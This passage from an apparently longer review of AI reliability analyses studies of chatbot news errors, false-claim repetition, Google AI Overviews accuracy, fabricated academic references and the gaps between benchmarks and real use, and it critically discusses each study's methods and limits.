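The BBC took part in both studies, and the AI answers from its part of each are the closest thing this field has to trend data. There were 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025.

| Significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 | By product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | In 2025, about half of Gemini's answers and a third of the others' |
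| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | Gemini fell from 46% to 25%; ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve |
| Context | 22% | 13% | Gemini fell from 36% to 5%; Copilot and Perplexity barely changed |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% | All improved, Copilot and Gemini most |

On sourcing, Copilot's rate fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

The overall 14-point fall is too large to be chance. If the answers were independent, the plausible range would be about 6 to 22 points. The 6-point fall in accuracy faults is less certain, since samples of this size could differ by that much even if the assistants hadn't changed. So the answers clearly improved in several ways, but the evidence that they became more truthful is weak.

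ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, which explains why its accuracy did not improve. The BBC's comparison therefore does not test whether newer OpenAI models make fewer errors. The switch from mostly paid to free versions may also have hidden some improvement. On the other hand, coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so the second round had fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants.

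In October 2025 the EBU was looking for a way to repeat the research regularly, but it seems not to have published another round. No broadcaster study on this scale covers the assistants of 2026.

### Finding the source of a quotation

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a narrower test of eight AI search tools, published in March 2025 in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave each tool one excerpt from each of 200 articles, 10 from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries (htxt, 2025). For each excerpt, the tool had to identify the article, including its headline and original publisher (GovTech, *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?*).

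The AI tools tested answered incorrectly more than 60% of the time and rarely admitted uncertainty, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek reported error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT Search was the only tool that answered all 200 queries. It was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

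These rates measure whether a tool can locate a document. They are closer to the EBU's sourcing category than to its accuracy category, and they don't mean that 60% of the news information AI search tools give is false. A publisher can block a tool from its site, but the tool should then respond that it can't find the article instead of naming the wrong one.

The Next Web wrote in May 2026 that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", citing a different study that found ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok unreliable on news, including election news. That finding is a reason for caution before an election, but it can't show whether the tools have improved at the Tow Center's task.

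### What happened when chatbots stopped declining to answer

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. Unlike the EBU, it deliberately chooses claims that are likely to mislead. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

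The rest of the responses were debunks, which corrected the false claim. The table also includes the July 2025 audit NewsGuard reported in *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Repeated it, out of answers given | 26% | 21% | 35% |

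False claims nearly doubled between the two Augusts, but debunks increased too. Chatbots gave 31 more answers per 100 prompts, of which 14 were debunks and 17 were false. OpenAI's change from o1 to o3, described earlier, followed almost the same pattern. The share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling in false claims per 100 prompts.

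NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search. Chatbots that used to cite their training cutoff now search the web, and they sometimes rely on sites that propagandists set up for them to find. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that web access and fewer refusals also made chatbots more accurate on some prompts, which is consistent with the rise in debunks.

But this explanation can't account for the jump between July and August 2025. The chatbots already answered 95% of prompts in July, when 20% of responses repeated a false claim, compared with 35% in August. The choice of claims is a more likely cause. NewsGuard's 2026 audits used ten false claims each. If the 2025 audits used about as many, a single claim that every chatbot repeated would have raised the overall rate by 10 points. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025 instead of August 2025, it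 would have found almost no increase in false claims and far more debunks.

Results for individual products are even less certain. Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), the June 2025 report, covers about 330 answers, or 30 for each of 11 chatbots. If the August audit was similar, Claude's rate of 10%, the lowest according to Euronews (2025), represents three answers. Its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. Perplexity's rise from zero to 46% in a year is too large to be chance. Yet Perplexity had the fewest faulty answers in the EBU study a few months earlier, so a chatbot that does well on common news questions may still repeat planted falsehoods.

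In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran another audit in May but released the report only on request. Monthly results vary so much that the public figures don't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse at resisting false claims.

### Chatbots and the news in 2026

The largest test of chatbots on current news ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each about a detail in a BBC article from the same day. The articles were in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

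These scores are much better than the broadcasters' results would suggest, partly because the questions were multiple choice. Each had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. With search turned off, the chatbots still got 51% to 61% right on events that had happened after their training, presumably by ruling out unlikely options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy across all the chatbots fell from 87% to about 71%. Users don't normally get options, so an error rate of nearly 30% is the better guide for questions about such fine details. Gemini 3 Flash, which came first, had also written the questions, and Suzgun and colleagues caution against reading much into its narrow lead.

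The chatbots erred more often in finding the right source than in understanding it. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 33% it found a source on the same topic with different details. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, but the BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. The researchers counted this as an error, though the figure came from a real source and might not have badly misled a reader who wanted a rough idea. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

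Small mistakes in the question reduced accuracy far more. The researchers changed one fact in each of a set of English questions, as if the user had misremembered a story. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on the unaltered versions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.

Chatbots did better with false premises in a test that NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and asked six chatbots two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Overall, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled.

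NPR's result probably differs from the Stanford result because NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in NPR's test, and other outlets may have done so too. In the Stanford test, Suzgun and colleagues had just invented the false details, so nobody had published corrections of them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that chatbots give more false information when reliable sources on a topic are scarce.

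NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, a baseline that the other news audits lack. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. NPR had taken part in the EBU study and shares other publishers' interests, so its finding in the chatbots' favour is more convincing than the same finding would be from an AI company.

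The comparison counted only complete failures, however, so it left out answers that repeated a false story and added a doubt much later. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point* and didn't express any doubt until the sixth paragraph. NPR didn't count such answers as debunks either, since a reader who stopped early could have believed the story.

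The benchmark gains described earlier suggest that newer chatbots do better on news questions, but no published audit of this kind has tested GPT-6 Astra or any other model released after July 2026.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google places written answers called AI Overviews above its search results. People see them without choosing to use a chatbot, so their errors reach a very large audience. In NPR's test, the summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, taken together, debunked false stories more often than not, but they failed more often than the search results below them. Google's summaries did better than Bing's, which failed most of the time. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and Google has updated some of its responses. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore overstate any general improvement.

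The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times by running the 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google search twice. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Wrong answers fell by two fifths after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A few of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in SimpleQA's answer key.

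beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the Times's conclusion that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles over 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would mean 51 million wrong answers an hour. But this assumes that every search produces an overview and that the average search is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Many searches don't produce one, and the average search is probably easier, so the true number could be far lower but still in the millions.

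The overviews became more accurate, but their links became less useful for checking the answers. The Decoder reports that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of correct answers at first and 56% later. The share of all answers that were correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, found a much lower rate. The researchers split overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Most of these unsupported claims were missing from the cited pages, and NPR notes that only a small fraction were fabricated.

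The two results are closer than they look because Oumi judged whole answers, while Xu and colleagues judged single claims. By the formula given earlier, if 11% of claims lack support, an answer with seven claims has a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The exact match with Oumi's result is a coincidence, since the questions and checking methods also differed, but judging whole answers rather than single claims could explain most of the gap.

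Accuracy looks worse on health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. An AI grader compared Google's AI overviews with criteria that doctors had written for each question. Of the 861 overviews given a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. But for 2,065 questions, the doctors had also named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for these questions made at least one. One overview advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

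Of the overviews that passed the general check, 28% still contained an error that doctors had anticipated. A grader asked whether an answer is broadly correct can easily miss a mistake that a grader given a specific description of it will find. The 22.2% applies only to questions where doctors expected a particular error. Such errors appeared in 13% of all 3,474 usable overviews, but that figure leaves out errors the doctors didn't foresee.

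The overviews earned only 54% of the available points for accuracy, but 89% of the lost points were for information they left out and only 11% for errors they stated. HealthBench questions are longer than most searches and reward longer answers than Google's summaries usually give, but the main results were similar for short questions. Omissions can still be dangerous. Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews recommended care with suitable urgency for 94.9% of the 413 questions that described a possible emergency, but failed to do so for about 21.

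## How reliable are the references that AI gives in research and health answers?

A reference is unreliable if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Models that write references from memory still invent many of them. Web search makes invented references much rarer, but the cited page may still not support the claim. In tests of AI research tools from 2025 and 2026, the cited page supported between 39% and 94% of claims, depending on the tool and on how strictly the researchers judged support.

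### How researchers check references

A person or program can check whether a source exists by looking up its title, authors and identifier in databases such as Crossref and Google Scholar. The identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to an article. Checking whether the source supports a claim requires opening it and comparing the two. Most large studies use a language model for this and have people review a sample of its results.

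Even checking whether a reference exists can produce large errors. The first version of İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), from January, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not lead to a source. The corrected version, from November, puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14%. The original program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the words after them. It also counted pieces of tables as references. Of the 939 citations it flagged, İlter could trace 731 to a real entry in a reference list, and none of those was fabricated.

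For the corrected version, İlter read the authors' source files, checked doubtful entries by hand, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The original program had missed all 13. Another 45 references pointed to real works but had a wrong identifier or an altered title or name. Counting these as fabricated would have raised the total to 58, more than four times the correct figure.

Researchers disagree about how to treat references to real papers that contain mistakes, such as a wrong venue or an incomplete author list. When *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checkers, counted flags on these references as false alarms instead of successes, 16 of the 20 checkers it compared changed rank and a different one came first. Conference rules don't settle the question. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, put non-existent papers and very inaccurate details in the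 same category.

Checkers also miss fabricated references that contain real details. Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. A program that checked only preprint numbers would have accepted one of them, which gave the correct number for a paper called Self-Refine but had false authors and a title ending "with GPT-4".

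### References written from memory

In 2023 Walters and Wilder checked 636 citations in literature reviews that ChatGPT had written. According to *AI-assisted peer review*, GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

*Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (Nature, 2025) describes a test of GPT-5 by Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The test used ScholarQA-CS, a set of computer-science questions that call for a short literature review. Without web access, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong. That figure includes real references with errors, so the share it invented was lower. Nature reports that GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, which would put GPT-4o's error rate at about 78% if the two models gave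 similar numbers of citations.

Error rates vary widely with the subject and the task. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. It invented nearly 20% of the 176 references, and 45% of the rest had errors such as a wrong DOI, which leaves about 44% fully correct. GPT-4o's implied rate on computer-science questions is far worse. GPT-4's 18% in 2023 and GPT-5's 39% in 2025 therefore don't show that models got worse. On the same questions, GPT-5 made about half as many errors as GPT-4o.

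Newer models can still invent many of the references they give. In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot report that, across 100 research questions, GPT-5.2 invented 59% of the papers it cited and Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62%, while the search tool SciWeave invented none. The post promotes SciWeave, and the high rates suggest that the other two models were citing papers without searching for them. The results are therefore a fair warning about using a model without search, but a poor basis for comparing SciWeave with other search tools.

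### Invented references in published papers

Far fewer invented references reach print than chatbots produce, because authors can remove them before submitting a paper and reviewers can catch others, but the number in print has risen quickly. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.

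The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and had people check the references its software flagged. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 papers. Each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers.

Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI examined more than 4,000 journal papers, book chapters and conference papers from 2025, drawn at random from five large publishers. Software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one invalid reference, 22 had only real references among those flagged, and 13 were unclear. The 65 cases are about 1.6% of the sample, and Naddaf and Quill estimate that the same rate across all scholarly publishing would mean more than 110,000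 affected publications in 2025. The rate in the sample could be higher, because nobody checked the remaining publications by hand.

The largest biomedical audit is Topaz, Roguin and Gupta's *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to The Lancet covering 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The researchers compared each reference with the database record for its PubMed identifier, a number unique to each medical paper, then searched four databases for the titles that didn't match. This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In a sample of 500, reviewers agreed with 91% of the system's fabrication verdicts, but the test couldn't show how many fabrications the system missed.

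| Publications | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.3% in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | at least 1.6% |
| Open-access biomedical papers | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the share of references hallucinated by language models without judging each reference individually. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives and tracked the share they couldn't find. That share was stable from 2020 to late 2022. They treated it as the normal level of typing errors, parsing faults and gaps in databases, and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing preprints),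 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 1.91% on SSRN (social science) and 0.27% in a sample of papers from PubMed Central (biomedical journals).

The researchers estimate that the four archives received 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued through December. The estimate could be too high if authors also began to cite more obscure works that databases don't cover. But the excess of references missing from databases was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavy use of AI, which supports the researchers' explanation that AI caused it.

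The two biomedical results differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, which is one in 7,700 references at about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues reported a rate of 0.27%, or one in 370. A likely reason for the difference is that Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so they could count it only if the author, a chatbot or the publisher's software attached a wrong one. Their figures are good evidence that fabricated references are increasing, but they probably greatly underestimate the total.

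Reference errors were common before ChatGPT, but most were misspelt names or wrong years in references to real papers. The available evidence suggests that very few references were invented. Neither large audit gives a reliable rate for that period, because Topaz and colleagues start in 2023 and Zhao, Wang and colleagues subtract the earlier level from their results. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as invented, all in recent papers. At SIGCSE TS, a leading conference in the field, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

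Journals and conferences stop many fabricated references. The co-editor of one political-economy journal told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references. The ICLR 2026 chairs wouldn't tell Naddaf and Quill how many submissions they had rejected, but *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) uses 807 fabricated citations from 647 submissions that the conference rejected without full review.

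However, when Zhao, Wang and colleagues tracked bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The two findings are compatible because the researchers could track only the papers that journals accepted. Journals seem to be better at rejecting papers with fake references than at correcting the ones they publish. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in the Lancet audit.

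### Do cited sources support the claims?

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people grade how well citations supported the answers from four answer engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only 51.5% of sentences had full support from their citations. The second figure is lower because some sentences had no citation, or had citations that supported only part of what they stated.

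Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. For answers that used web search, a language model checked each claim against the pages the chatbot had cited or retrieved. The citation directly after a claim supported it about 30% to 46% of the time across these conversations and a separate set of controlled tests.

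Other citations in the same answer supported many of the remaining claims, and pages that the chatbot had found but not cited supported others. A misplaced citation makes an answer harder to check. Roughly 15% to 20% of claims, or somewhat more, had no support in any of these pages. Amani and colleagues rated these unsupported claims as less accurate, at 2.84 out of 5 compared with 3.47 for claims that ChatGPT's adjacent citation supported.

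Deep-research tools run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130 and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
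|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low. The AI judge failed claims it was unsure about, as well as those the page contradicted or didn't mention. The program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it. If a model wrote two sentences of its own and then one with a source, all three had to match that source.

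*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports much higher support rates, 78% to 94%, for earlier systems on DeepResearch Bench, one of the two question sets that Onweller and colleagues used. Older systems are unlikely to have been so much better at citing, so most of the gap must come from how the studies matched claims to sources and judged whether the sources supported them.

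More searching doesn't necessarily help. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. The rule about uncited sentences may also contribute to the drop, if reports based on more searches contain longer passages between citations.

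AI tools can also drop supported claims and their citations when revising a report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's deep-research tool lost an average of seven supported claims and 11 citations when it revised a draft. Anyone who asks for changes after checking the first version therefore needs to check the citations again.

### Sources in medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that splits a model's answer to a medical question into statements and checks each against the sources the model gave. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The other models did worse, with up to 90% of answers not fully supported.

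The GPT-4o figures imply that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers, as other errors do. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but about half of GPT-4o's answers were. A patient who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has reason to distrust the others.

An unsupported statement may still be true, but the reader can't use the citation to confirm it. Links in medical answers also fail unusually often. When Rao and colleagues tested three models with search on questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine didn't work, compared with 4.0% of its links in mathematics. In healthcare and medicine, 7.1% of GPT-5.1's links and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links didn't work.

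People also cite sources that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined studies of medical papers, most of them from before ChatGPT, and found that about 17% of references didn't properly support the statement they were cited for, and roughly half of those errors were serious. By that standard, an AI tool with 80% support is only slightly worse than the medical literature, though one with 50% is much worse. The comparison is rough because specialists judged the papers, while language models judged most of the AI answers.

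### From invented sources to unsupportive ones

These results suggest that search changes the main type of error. Without search, a fifth or more of the references a model lists may not exist. With search, most references are real, and the more common problem is that they don't support the claims they're cited for.

There is good evidence that search reduces the number of references AI invents. In the donated conversations, 1% to 2% of cited web addresses appeared to be invented. Rao and colleagues found 3% to 13% for ten older models and research tools. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Some of the addresses they counted may have been real pages that the archive missed. AI can also give a wrong address for a real article, so these rates aren't the same as the share of invented papers in a reference list.

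Invented web addresses are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. A link checker can't check whether a page supports the claim it is cited for, because that requires understanding both the claim and the page.

GPT-5.4's results in the table show why sources that don't support the claim are harder to notice. Every link worked, and about 94 in 100 led to a page on the right topic, but only 48 in 100 supported the claim. Someone who clicked each link and glanced at the page would notice about 6 of the 52 failures. Even if the judge was too strict and half of those 52 citations were acceptable, the reader would miss most of the bad ones.

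It is less clear whether AI citations have become more or less likely to support the claims they accompany since 2023. Liu, Zhang and Liang measured a support rate of 74.5%, which falls within the 39% to 94% range from later studies, and the studies' methods differ too much to reveal a trend. Citations that don't support their claims may make up a growing share of errors simply because invented citations have become rarer.

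Published papers don't yet show the expected fall in invented references. The rate in biomedical papers was still rising in early 2026, long after search became a standard feature of chatbots. This may be partly because many of those papers were written months earlier and some authors still use models without search. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed to the steep rise from mid-2024 by making it easier to hand over the whole task of finding references. The total number of invented references can then rise even if each reference the AI gives is less likely to be invented.

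Both large audits count only sources that don't exist, not real ones that authors misuse, so a fall in these counts wouldn't show that references had become reliable either. Mohammad Hosseini, a research-ethics specialist at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations from AI are the "bigger and more important problem". The audits can't show whether he is right. To find out, specialists would need to compare claims with their sources in random samples of papers from before and after ChatGPT, using the same rules for both.

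## Are real questions harder than benchmark questions?

Real questions are harder than benchmark questions for some tasks and easier for others. Models make more errors on follow-up questions, very long documents, false premises and questions with no available answer, and most benchmarks contain few of these. But some benchmarks are deliberately harder than ordinary use. Part of the gap between benchmark and real-world error rates arises because many people use cheaper models and lower reasoning settings than those that produce the best scores.

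### How the mix of questions affects the error rate

An overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates on different types of question:

*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ,

where *w* is the share of questions of each type and *e* is the model's error rate on that type. In a hypothetical example, 80% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 20% are hard, while a deployed product gets 40% easy questions and 60% hard ones.

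| | Error rate on easy questions | Error rate on hard questions | Benchmark | Deployed product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| New model | 0.2% | 8% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Reduction | 80% | 20% | 37% | 24% |

The error rate is higher in the product than on the benchmark, and it also fell by a smaller proportion, because most of the progress was on easy questions. If errors had fallen by the same proportion on easy and hard questions, the benchmark and the product would have shown the same proportional improvement. A difference in mix therefore makes a benchmark overstate progress only when models improve faster on the types of question that make up a larger share of the benchmark than of the product's questions.

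OpenAI's results for o3 and gpt-5-thinking fit this pattern, since the ratio of the production error rate to the LongFact error rate was higher for gpt-5-thinking, the newer model. The mix of questions can produce such an increase by itself, though it may not be the only reason.

The mix of questions can also change over time. If people trust the new model with more difficult work, and hard questions rise from 60% to 80% of the total, the product's error rate goes back up to 6.4%. That was the old model's rate, even though the new model is better on every type of question.

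### Obscure and recent facts

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around facts that are hard to find. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. After each one, another model plays the user and asks two follow-ups. Except on coding questions, the tested model must cite its sources. A judge opens them and counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it.

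On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had an average hallucination rate of 30%, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search had 38%. On LongFact, the GPT-5 models' rate was around 1% even without search. Part of the difference comes from scoring, since only HalluHard counts a true claim with a bad citation as an error. Part also comes from LongFact's topics, which are unusually well documented on the web.

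To study obscurity more directly, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones, using the same wording for both. Models gave more false answers about the obscure items and abstained more often on the invented ones. The researchers suggest that training data contains traces of an obscure paper, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but nothing about an invented one. If so, models are more likely to give false answers about subjects that barely appear in their training data than about subjects that don't appear at all.

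Evidence on recent facts is weaker. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 79.6% for events of 2020 and 82.3% for events of 2022. This gap is small, and the study covers only small open models and excludes prompts that a model almost always got right or wrong. The outdated answers about the pope in the broadcasters' audit are a better reason to expect errors on recent facts.

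### False premises

Benchmark writers usually check that their questions make sense, but users misremember things and may ask questions with false premises. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 coding prompts with false premises. When a prompt named a nonexistent package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, the models fabricated an answer 94% of the time. The rate was much lower when the flaw was visible, at 14% for a misspelled package name and 5% for an altered version of a classic problem.

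In Churilov's test, where the user didn't suggest a package, only 4% to 5% of the packages that models named did not exist. So a model that rarely invents a package itself may still accept one that the user has invented. If a model makes errors on 4% of ordinary requests and 94% of those naming a nonexistent package, its overall error rate rises from 4% to 8.5% when one request in 20 names such a package. How often programmers name nonexistent packages is unknown.

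These results seem to conflict with the finding that models often abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers. The form of the request may explain the difference. "I don't know" is a natural answer to a short question about a painting, but a user who requests code expects a finished product, and a model can write plausible code that uses a nonexistent package.

### Follow-up questions

Most hallucination benchmarks use single questions with no follow-up. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 threads from a Reddit forum where patients ask verified medical professionals for advice. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 threads, and a grading model compared each answer with the professional's. An answer got full marks only if its explanation, advice, warnings and level of urgency all matched.

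GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72 to 47. Across the models, the share of wrong answers roughly tripled.

Scores may have fallen on the follow-up questions because the models' earlier mistakes misled them or because the questions were harder. To test this, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the professionals' own, which should have restored the scores if earlier mistakes were the main cause. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, from 59 to 50, and two other models also did worse. Only Claude Haiku clearly improved, by less than four points. The follow-ups were therefore harder in themselves, or at least harder to answer as one particular doctor had, which is plausible because the marking was strict.

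Errors also clustered within conversations. GPT-5 was wrong 39% of the time after a wrong answer but 6% after a fully correct one. Supplying good earlier answers didn't help, so it is more likely that some conversations are difficult throughout than that one error leads to the next.

Spreading a question over several turns can cause errors even when the question is no harder. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models questions from three clinical benchmarks and presented the answer options over several turns. This reduced the models' accuracy, and how often they abstained when offered a wrong suggestion, by up to 30% on average and by 65% for some models. Models that had first abstained later accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate.

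*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models lose performance when a question is spread over a conversation, and that searching for documents doesn't remove this loss, though good design can reduce it. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-question performance. With some search methods, merging the conversation back into one question recovered the whole loss.

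Hallucination rates can rise or fall as a conversation goes on. On HalluHard, they rose in the tasks that required citations, partly because models repeated wrong references from their first answer. They fell in coding because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

### Other languages and long documents

The clearest evidence on language comes from the Stanford news test described earlier, in which chatbots did worst in Hindi. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions. They chose most of the questions for making models hallucinate and included no matching English set, so high error rates on this benchmark can't show that Arabic questions are harder than English ones.

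Long documents have a clearer effect. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database of known facts and asked 35 open models about people and things that the documents didn't mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated answers to 1.2% of these questions, and other strong models did so for 5–7%. Rates nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model tested at 200,000 tokens exceeded 10%.

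Google's FACTS grounding test goes up to 32,000 tokens, the shortest length in this study. A good score on it is weak evidence of how well a model will perform when a user uploads several long contracts at once.

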